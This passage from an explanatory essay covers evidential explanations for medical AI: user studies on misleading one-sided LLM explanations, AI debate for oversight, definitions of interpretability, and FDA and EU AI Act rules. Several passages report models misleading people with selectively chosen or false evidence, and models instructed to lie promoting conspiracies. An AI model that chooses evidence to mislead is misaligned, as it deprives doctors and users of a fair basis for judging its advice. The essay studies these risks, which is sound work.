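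Heat maps can add little even when the model's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. Adding a saliency heat map raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance.

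*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes a result in the other direction. Members of the public interpreted radiology reports with a model's help. On tasks that both they and the model got wrong, the explanation for the model's wrong prediction moved people towards the right one. The explanation was presumably "revealing" in Kayser's sense.

### An explanation or the passages behind it

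Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) came closer to comparing selected evidence with unselected evidence in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. For each claim, a search program found the ten most relevant paragraphs in Wikipedia. One group read those paragraphs, and another read a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs, arguing that the claim was true or false.

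The table gives the share of correct judgements. The last two columns split the claims by whether the one-sided explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
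| One explanation for and one against | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Many of them wrote that it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. On those claims, people who read the passages did slightly better than people without help, though not much better than guessing.

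Putting the passages next to the explanation didn't clearly solve the problem. People who had both were right about 43% of the claims that the explanation got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. Besides being selective, the wrong explanations often contained false statements.

The ChatGPT model in this experiment was GPT-3.5, from mid-2023, and it made mistakes that a current model would rarely make. For example, it said the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York was false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people did reject a wrong explanation, 41% of their reasons were contradictions like this one. A newer model would be wrong less often, but its explanations might also contain fewer such clues for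 readers.

Warren and colleagues used a newer model in their fact-checking experiment, and their participants mostly did not follow its wrong verdicts. Participants saw the same two documents the model had received before it gave its verdict, so the verdict had not influenced which documents they saw. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the program's logic. Such errors are easier to spot when the evidence includes whatever the explanation left out.

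### Showing the other side

One possible remedy for misleading one-sided evidence is to show both sides, which is also part of Miller's proposal. Si and colleagues tried this by having ChatGPT write one explanation of why each claim was true and another of why it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right (last row of the table).

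At those rates, two-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the two-sided version did worse overall, at about 69% correct. It also didn't significantly beat the plain passages in either column.

The problem was false balance, because a model that has to argue for both sides will also argue for the wrong one, and ChatGPT made up facts when it had to. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth in its explanation against the claim, but third in its explanation supporting it. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had to guess between two confident paragraphs. People most often chose the side that seemed more convincing, which is reasonable only if the true side tends to be more convincing.

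Evidence can create a false balance even if every item is true. Suppose the dermatologist's program always shows the closest melanoma and the closest harmless mole. She learns nothing from their diagnoses, since every patient gets one of each, and she can't see that the harmless mole ranked fortieth, behind 39 melanomas. Tschandl's display of 28 lesions in equal groups had the same drawback. A better design, which nobody seems to have tested, might show the five closest cases whatever their diagnosis, then add the closest case with a different diagnosis and give its rank.

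*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of showing people the most similar example with the contrary diagnosis. People without medical training decided whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia, using one labelled example of pneumonia and one normal X-ray for comparison. The "neutral" method picked the most similar example from each group. The "persuasive" method picked the most similar example with the model's predicted diagnosis and the least similar example with the other. Participants never saw the prediction.

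Liu and colleagues also compared two embeddings. One came from an ordinary classifier. For the other, they asked people which of two X-rays looked more like a third, and trained a network both to classify and to match those answers.

| How the program picked the two examples | Ordinary embedding | Embedding trained on human judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 63.8% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive | 77.0% | 90.0% |

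Randomly chosen examples gave 65.9%, so the closest contrary case did not help when the program's measure of closeness differed from a person's. With the better embedding, the contrary case helped considerably, but the persuasive method still scored 11 points higher.

A classifier of this kind was right about 97% of the X-rays, so nudging people towards its answer nearly always led them to the right one. When the classifier is wrong, the persuasive method shows the best available example for the wrong diagnosis and the worst for the right one. Liu and colleagues warn that this would probably cause over-reliance, and they don't recommend the method in practice. Choosing examples to support the model's verdict can look excellent in an experiment with an accurate model. To see the harm, researchers have to report separately the cases where the model was wrong.

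Another option is to show neither advice nor evidence when the program is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) reports a test with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat hospital patients. Hiding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from inaccurate ones, but did not eliminate it. But when clinicians saw a notice that a prediction had been withheld, they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

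### Two models and a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. It can also counteract a model's selection of evidence to fit its verdict, because each model can strengthen its case by bringing up what the other leaves out.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. Its 68 participants included equal numbers of people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who were sceptical of it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, argued for and against a claim over three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The models cited sources the researchers had supplied, and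 participants could ask questions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged, moving it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser had two large, opposite effects that nearly cancel out in the average, and both can be calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
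| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser arguing one side with real sources moved people slightly further from the truth when the adviser was wrong than towards it when the adviser was right. People who accepted the consensus abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. Among people sceptical of the consensus, debate's advantage over the single adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

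But this adviser was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to one that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would make more correct decisions with it than with a debate. Debate also takes time, about 11 minutes per session in this case.

A newer experiment with a stronger model supports debate less than its title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant change, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who had a single adviser. But the percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer. With two options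 to choose from, guessing could easily produce that score. The debate group also started 10 percentage points below the other group, which left it more room to improve.

Earlier experiments had mixed results too. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't fully read, but later experiments found that debate beat a single adviser when only the debaters had the text. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This suggests that debate helps mainly when it brings out facts the judge doesn't have.

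Debate also relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent sign of this when 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with a single model. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. These models were allowed to lie, and as the title indicates, a model held to the truth is less effective at promoting conspiracies. That is encouraging for factual disputes, where a false claim may have few true facts in its favor, but less so for diagnosis. A harmless mole can share many real features with a melanoma, so a model can argue for the wrong diagnosis using only true statements.

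## Does an explanation that leaves the mechanism unknown count as an interpretation?

The five biopsied lesions can help or mislead the dermatologist without revealing anything about how the program works. Researchers disagree about whether such evidence "interprets" the program, partly because they define the word differently. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, collects definitions of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Some definitions require only results that people can understand, while others require an account of the system's inner workings. The five lesions might satisfy the first kind but not the second. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* instead uses "interpretation" for the step that puts an explanation into terms a human expert can understand.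 *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds that researchers in medical AI still have no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation.

Calling a program "interpretable" can mislead the people who use it. A doctor may believe she knows why it chose "melanoma" when she knows only what happened to five other patients.

### Useful information of any kind

Lipton takes a broad view, in which an interpretation may aim to convey "useful information of any kind", as people do when they explain their own decisions. Doctors' explanations fit this view well. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* describes interviews with physicians, who said they explained diagnoses using logical arguments, examples, test results, images, analogies and emotional appeals, depending on the patient and the stage of the diagnosis. A patient given an analogy or a test result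 learns very little about how the physician reached her conclusion.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly proposes "Explanatory AI", systems that put the user's comprehension ahead of transparency about the algorithm. These systems would explain why a recommendation makes clinical sense, and would complement methods that describe the model.

The broad view excludes almost nothing. If any useful information counts, the dermatology textbook on the doctor's desk is an interpretation of the program, even though nothing in the book depends on the program. Lipton's own example, the nearest cases in the model's hidden layers, is narrower because the choice of cases depends on the model, though their biopsy results don't.

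### An account of the machinery

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want much more than this. They try to work out the algorithms that a neural network has learned, by examining and altering its internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation of this kind:

- It is *model-level*, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it, such as a search tool.
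- It is *ontic*, which means that it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, which means that it goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names real atoms but gives no steps.
- It is *falsifiable*, which means that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The five lesions are real and anyone can check the biopsies, but the lesions fail the third condition if the dermatologist's program didn't use them to get from the photograph to the label.

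Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, so the second program's method is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the first. It is not explanatorily faithful, because the first program takes different steps.

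This definition marks off one field of research, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that they don't mean it as a value judgement. They think other kinds of interpretability could well be useful, so someone can accept their definition and still call the five lesions another kind of interpretation.

Rudin (2018) takes a stricter view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She writes that in machine learning, "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works. She mainly criticizes building a second, simpler model to mimic an opaque one. The second model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the first. Even if it predicts the same outcomes, it may use different information. Her example is a program that predicts from age and criminal record whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Since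 both are correlated with race in the data, a mimic could reproduce most of the predictions from race and "explain" that the program predicts a prisoner's arrest because he is black, even though the program may never have used race. Rudin would call the output of such methods "summaries of predictions".

This argument applies only partly to the five lesions. They can't be a poor imitation of the program because they don't imitate it, but by Rudin's standard they would not count as an explanation of it.

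Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can understand from the start. One model she describes predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a county in Florida, these three rules did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed an opaque model. She suspects that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that when they do, at least one of them will be simple. This is plausible for tables of data with meaningful columns, but harder to believe for an assistant that answers typed questions about blood thinners, a kind of system that her article predates.

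She doesn't object to explaining by cases when the model actually uses those cases to reach its answer. She describes a network for naming birds that compares parts of a photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of training photographs, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Showing those comparisons describes the actual computation, but it doesn't explain why the network rates two throats as similar, because the network learned its own measure of similarity.

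### Does it matter what we call it?

Other writers think doctors should care less about either kind of interpretation and more about whether a program works. Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without assurance of benefits that outweigh the risk to patients (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*).

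London argues against giving up accuracy to get a simpler model. Showing five past cases alongside the output of the most accurate program available doesn't make the program less accurate, so his argument doesn't count against evidential explanations. It supports them only if trials show that they lead to better decisions.

The comparison with aspirin is also weak because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while a program's accuracy is often measured on stored cases, before any doctor has reacted to its advice. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate program may therefore do patients more good if doctors understand it better. The earlier formula for team accuracy shows that this is possible. Suppose that a doctor is right about 70% of the cases she decides herself. With an opaque program that is right 88% of the time, she sets aside 20% of its advice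 at random, and together they are right 84% of the time. With a clearer program that is right only 85% of the time, she sets aside 60% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice, and they reach 89%. But the formula doesn't depend on how she recognizes wrong advice, so if five past cases helped her recognize it equally well with the more accurate program, they would be right even more often.

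Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation, which describes how someone arrived at a judgement, and a justification, which gives reasons why the judgement is a good one. They complain that research on explainable AI has neglected justification. Their distinction clears up much of the dispute. The five lesions are an attempt to justify the label "malignant". Like any justification, they may be weak, and they may have played no part in how the program reached its label.

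If both questions have their own names, we may not need the disputed word. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) cite Krishnan (*Against Interpretability*, 2020) as doubting that the term "explainable AI" is useful. They would rather keep the term and always say for whom a system is explainable and for what purpose.

### Explanations for a particular person

Under a pragmatic theory, an explanation can be correct without being good. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) gives the example of a kindergarten boy who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher's answer may be correct even if the boy can't follow it, but it would then be a poor explanation for him.

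Nyrup and Robinson define a system as explainable to an audience, for some purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience information from which they can draw the conclusions they need. They describe a project by Sendak and colleagues, who built a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the program used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't want to know what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. The information they needed didn't describe the program's internal computation or provide evidence about a particular patient.

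One objection is that such a definition lets in too much. Nyrup and Robinson consider a program that predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma. If the relatives believe in astrology and only want a coherent story about the illness, the positions of the stars could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people rarely want only a coherent story, and that the astrological explanation fails once they also want accuracy. *The grasp-ability test* raises a similar worry about designers who only want doctors to trust a program, because they could achieve that by hypnotizing the doctors. The remedy in both cases is to choose a better purpose, such as making right decisions more often.

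Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also makes understanding the goal, and he accepts some loss of truth to reach it. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and he argues that a simplified model of an opaque program can help people in the same way. He includes examples and analogies among the possible routes to understanding. But he thinks that knowing only what a program is for and what it does is not enough to understand it, and that people need an approximate model of it to understand even single decisions.

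So a pragmatic account doesn't automatically make the five lesions an interpretation of the program. Nyrup and Robinson say that information can make a system explainable, in their sense, without being an explanation *of* that system. The dermatologist may get everything she needs to decide about surgery from the five lesions and still learn nothing about the program.

### Replacing the model

A thought experiment can show how much information an explanation gives about a model's mechanism. We replace the model with another that gives the same answer to every possible input but computes it differently, then produce the explanation again by the same procedure. If the explanation is guaranteed to stay the same, it gave no specific information about how the first model worked. This test uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction, since the two models behave the same but differ in their internal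 steps.

A separate search for medical literature is the simplest case. If the search uses only the patient's details and the program's answer, it will return the same articles, because neither input has changed.

Neighbours in the model's own embedding usually do change. Suppose the network in the earlier four-mole example adds the two numbers in a mole's embedding and answers "malignant" if the total is above 1.3. The new mole is at (0.8, 0.6), so its total is 1.4. A second network halves the second number, which puts the new mole at (0.8, 0.3). It then counts that number twice when adding, so the total is still 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. The two networks give every mole the same total and therefore the same answer, but the new mole's closest past case is A, a melanoma, in the first network and D, a benign mole, in the second.

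In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the displayed cases are part of the mechanism. With three neighbours, the classifier labels a new mole malignant because two of the three closest cases were melanomas. If a network gave the same answers without looking at any past cases, a separate search could still display the same three moles and biopsy results, but they would no longer be the reason for the answer. The test therefore works better on a display's claims than on its pictures.

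| Claim | After the replacement |
| --- | --- |
| "This guideline recommends removing lesions like this one." | Still true |
| "Two of these three past lesions were melanomas." | Still true |
| "The program treats these three lesions as the most similar." | Usually false |
| "The program answered 'malignant' because two of these three were melanomas." | False, unless the new program also counts past cases |

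Evidential explanations therefore differ in how much they reveal about the model. A guideline may reveal nothing about it. Neighbours from the model's own embedding show something about how it represents cases, and the cases that a classifier counts to make its prediction show its last step. But if a neural network produced the embedding, the earlier steps remain unknown.

### Is this a fair test?

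Someone who shares Lipton's broad view can object that the test assumes what is in dispute, because it measures information about the mechanism, and on that view an interpretation doesn't have to contain any. This is a good objection to using the test as a definition, but a doctor can still use the test to find out which of her beliefs about the program a display supports.

The test is also too strict about explanations of behaviour. Rudin discusses *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change in the input that would have reversed the answer, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan". This explanation gives information about the model, even though it stays true for any model that gives the same answers, regardless of its internals. Similarly, if two networks give identical scores to all possible pictures, saliency maps that show how strongly each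 part of a picture affects the score must be identical for both. To separate these explanations from the guideline, we can replace the model with one that agrees about the present patient but behaves differently on other inputs. The counterfactual may then be false and the map may change, but the guideline stays the same.

A change in the explanation doesn't always reflect a change in the model's reasons, either. The two networks in the mole example do practically the same calculation in different units. They don't seem to have different reasons for calling the mole malignant, yet one display shows a melanoma as the closest case and the other shows a harmless mole. Which case is closest can depend on arbitrary details of how a network stores information, as well as on what it has learned.

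The opposite mistake is possible if the replacement is too similar to the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a hypothesis that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they get larger and better at prediction. If so, two good networks trained separately might retrieve the same five lesions because they work alike. The unchanged display would then be little evidence of whether the lesions reflect the model's mechanism.

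Finally, the test can miss evidence that the model used as an input. If an assistant reads three guidelines before answering, its replacement would be given the same three, so the list on the screen wouldn't change. But one of those guidelines may have determined the answer. To find out whether one did, researchers have to keep the model and change the evidence, as Bussotti and colleagues did with fact-checking systems.

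### What evidence about a patient can't tell us about the program

An engineer or a hospital may mainly need to decide whether to use the program at all. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists fidelity to the model and usefulness to the user as separate criteria. An independent literature search could be very useful to a doctor but have no fidelity to the model, because it doesn't describe the model.

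Leaving the mechanism unknown matters when a program has a hidden flaw. Rudin recounts that Zech and colleagues noticed their network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the image. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs.

Such a flaw can escape notice. Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 patients, 50 of them with portable machines. Pneumonia is present in 40 of those 50 patients and 10 of the others. A program that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds the word "portable" on an X-ray will be right about 80 of the 100 patients. Its "pneumonia" answers will be right four times out of five, and a literature search can find accurate articles about pneumonia to accompany them. At another hospital, where every machine is portable and a quarter of the patients have pneumonia, the same program will answer "pneumonia" for everyone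 and be right 25% of the time.

Good evidence about each patient might let doctors at the second hospital catch many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't tell them that the mistakes had a common cause. Neighbours from the program's own embedding might do better, because they would probably all be portable X-rays and someone might notice. Rudin is confident that people would have noticed the flaw with an interpretable model, or even with an explanation of an opaque one. That seems optimistic for busy clinicians, since most clinicians in the experiment on respiratory failure didn't benefit much from heat maps that pointed at irrelevant bone. An auditor who compares hundreds of maps has a better chance of noticing the flaw.

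Evidence about the case doesn't help an audit of discrimination either. A display of similar past prisoners, most of whom were arrested again, can't show whether the program used race, even if the display is accurate.

A person can predict what a program will do in new conditions only if they know what its answers depend on. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from street cameras. If its predictions depend on a view of the main road leading there, an engineer can foresee problems with the predictions when roadworks divert that traffic. If they depend instead on a car park in another part of the city, she may know exactly which pixels matter, but not why they predict a jam or when they will stop doing so. Knowing the mechanism helps her only if she can connect it with what she knows about traffic.

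Testing can also reveal many of these problems without examining the model's internals. If the second hospital had tried the X-ray program on a few hundred of its own patients, it would have seen the failure at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so behaviour on past cases can't guarantee behaviour on unfamiliar ones. That is true, but explaining only part of the network's mechanism can't guarantee it either. Their field also depends on an unproven conjecture, which they call "explanatory optimism", that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such networks.

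### How much a mechanism helps with one decision

*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says that human oversight works only if clinicians can understand how a system reaches its output. This seems too strong for a single patient. The clinicians who doubted the program's estimate for the eighth infant could check the child again and decide what to do without knowing how the program had reached 76%.

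A complete account of the mechanism might not have helped them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has one perfectly faithful explanation, the full trace of its calculation for a given input. This trace amounts to a proof that the input produces the output, but it is far too long to be illuminating. Shorter accounts often leave out what a doctor needs. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for a picture of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that highlighting the areas of a breast scan that led a program to call a patient high-risk gives a physician who disagrees little reason to change her mind.

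Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example that seems to support the other side. They argue that someone advised by an AI to buy a stock should want reasons beyond the AI's past success. But the reasons they describe are facts about the business, which are evidence about the stock and could come from an accountant who has never seen the AI. They add that such reasons are especially important if the AI might be trying to mislead the buyer. But true facts about the business may not be enough then, because the AI could choose the ones that suit it. Knowing how it chose them, or why it recommended the stock, would then be directly relevant to this purchase.

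Knowing the mechanism also helps with single decisions when the model is simple. A judge who reads the three rules for predicting arrests can see immediately that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and can take it into account herself. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, but she suspects many judges don't know this.

The dermatologist has the same problem with the mole that doubled in size. Suppose the program puts the chance of melanoma at 60%, and such growth is four times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles that otherwise look the same. If the program was given only one photograph, she should multiply the odds of 1.5 by 4, which gives a chance of about 86%. If it also had the patient's earlier photographs and fully accounted for the growth, the chance is still 60%, and multiplying by 4 would count the growth twice. To tell which case applies, she needs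 to know what information the program was given and, if that included the growth, how much the growth changed the estimate.

She also needs to know how the search selected the five lesions, because if it chose cases to match the label, she learns nothing new from their diagnoses. She can judge the evidence without seeing inside the network, but only if somebody tells her these things.

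## What do medical regulators and European law require?

The law can require a developer to tell the dermatologist some of these things. In the United States, the developer's duties depend first on whether its software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and many need its clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, provided that health professionals can review the basis for its advice themselves. Showing evidence can therefore exempt software from the FDA's device requirements, which gives developers a commercial reason to show it.

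### Four conditions for staying outside the device rules

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and the FDA still listed it as final in September. Only the statute is binding, so developers may satisfy it in other ways than the FDA recommends. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these conditions:

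1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

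Under the third condition, the FDA accepts software that lists options, even ranked ones, but not software that directs the professional's judgement. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, such software could previously only provide a list. The older rule was closer to Miller's Prudence than to Bluster, although a ranked list need not include evidence against its first choice.

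The fourth condition is the most relevant to evidential explanations. The FDA recommends giving the professional both evidence about the answer and information about the model.

| What the FDA recommends showing | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| The guidelines or studies behind the recommendation | The answer |
| How the patient's facts match the criteria in a guideline | The answer |
| Missing or unexpected data about the patient | Both |
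| Which inputs the software needs and why they matter | The model |
| The general method, such as statistical modeling or machine learning | The model |
| The development data and the results of validation studies | The model |

A developer can provide most of this information about the model without giving a mechanistic explanation of how the network computes its outputs.

In two of the FDA's examples, whether a program meets the fourth condition depends on the evidence it provides, not on what happens inside it. One program ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the condition because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarizes the strength of each and points out those that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it fails because it doesn't provide the full reports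 or identify the closest studies.

Comparing a patient with similar patients can also help a program meet the fourth condition. In another example, a program suggests follow-up for someone with chronic lung disease based on age and average daily steps. It compares the patient's steps with those of similar people in its database and warns the doctor if many days of data are missing.

A third program, which uses medical records and written mammography reports to suggest follow-up after a mammogram, fails for reasons more closely related to how it works. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but they don't adequately disclose which information it considers or give enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. The program also gives no information about the key variables that influenced a recommendation. In this example,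 the FDA expects the doctor to have some idea of what drove the result, though she doesn't need the full calculation.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition even if it presents its evidence well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review that evidence. The FDA also cites automation bias, which includes relying too heavily on the system and failing to act because it gave no prompt.

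The condition is about what the software lets professionals do, so a developer can meet it even if most users never open the sources, as happened in the experiment with Theta. The FDA adds only that some developers may need to test whether their design works for users.

### Why searching with an image is different

Software that fails the first condition is a device, regardless of the evidence it shows. The FDA counts dermatology and pathology pictures as medical images, so the dermatologist's program is a device even if its five biopsied cases are excellent evidence. One of the agency's examples is software that ranks possible diagnoses from the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image, which is a device even though it leaves the choice to the doctor.

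SMILY gives no diagnosis, and the guidance has no example of a tool that only retrieves similar images. If such a tool is meant for diagnosis, it probably still processes or analyzes images in the FDA's sense, though a developer could argue that a search doesn't interpret the picture. The network has to turn the picture into an embedding before it can search, and the FDA counts even enhancing or measuring an image as processing or analysis. A tool meant only for teaching might not count as a device, since software is a device only if it has a medical purpose.

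The FDA treats a radiologist's written report as medical information, so a program that reads the report and retrieves matching guidelines can meet the first condition. A program that retrieves the same guidelines by analyzing the scan can't, even if both show the doctor the same screen. One reasonable argument for this distinction is that a doctor can check whether the words in a report match a guideline, but not whether a network measured a scan correctly.

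A program that counts as a device can still be legal, but the FDA can require its developer to provide evidence that it is safe and effective, rather than leaving the doctor to judge the program from what it shows her.

### What European hospitals must be able to understand

Most of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the product. This covers most software that informs a diagnosis.

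Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This seems to require the developer to describe any explanations the system offers, but not to build a particular kind. Article 13 mainly requires information about the model, though similar cases or cited guidelines could help a hospital interpret the output.

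Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises a person who makes the decision. A general warning about this bias wouldn't tell a doctor which recommendations are wrong. She needs evidence about the patient to judge that, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the system to provide it.

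Neither article applies to diagnostic software yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed their start dates after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the postponement covers the Act's sections on duties for high-risk systems.

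| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, on explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Commission might also reduce the duties on medical software before they apply. The Omnibus lets it limit particular requirements of the AI Act where product law, including medical device law, already gives equivalent protection.

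### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organization bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

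This right covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency patient triage, pricing of health insurance and decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare. It doesn't include diagnostic software in general, so a program can be high-risk as a medical device without giving patients any right under Article 86.

Suppose a triage program gives a patient low priority, and she believes the long wait harmed her. The hospital might explain that the program ranked her by pulse, temperature and main complaint, and that a nurse confirmed the ranking without examining her. The patient would then know what part the program and the nurse each played, which she could not learn from a medical guideline or a diagram of the network.

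It is unclear whether she could use this right today. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed provisions, and Article 86 isn't one of them. But the right exists only if the system is "high-risk", and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

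The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a related right since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask an organization whether it makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organization must provide this information at least when a system makes a decision without real human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

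The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that assessment.

The Court held that the company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

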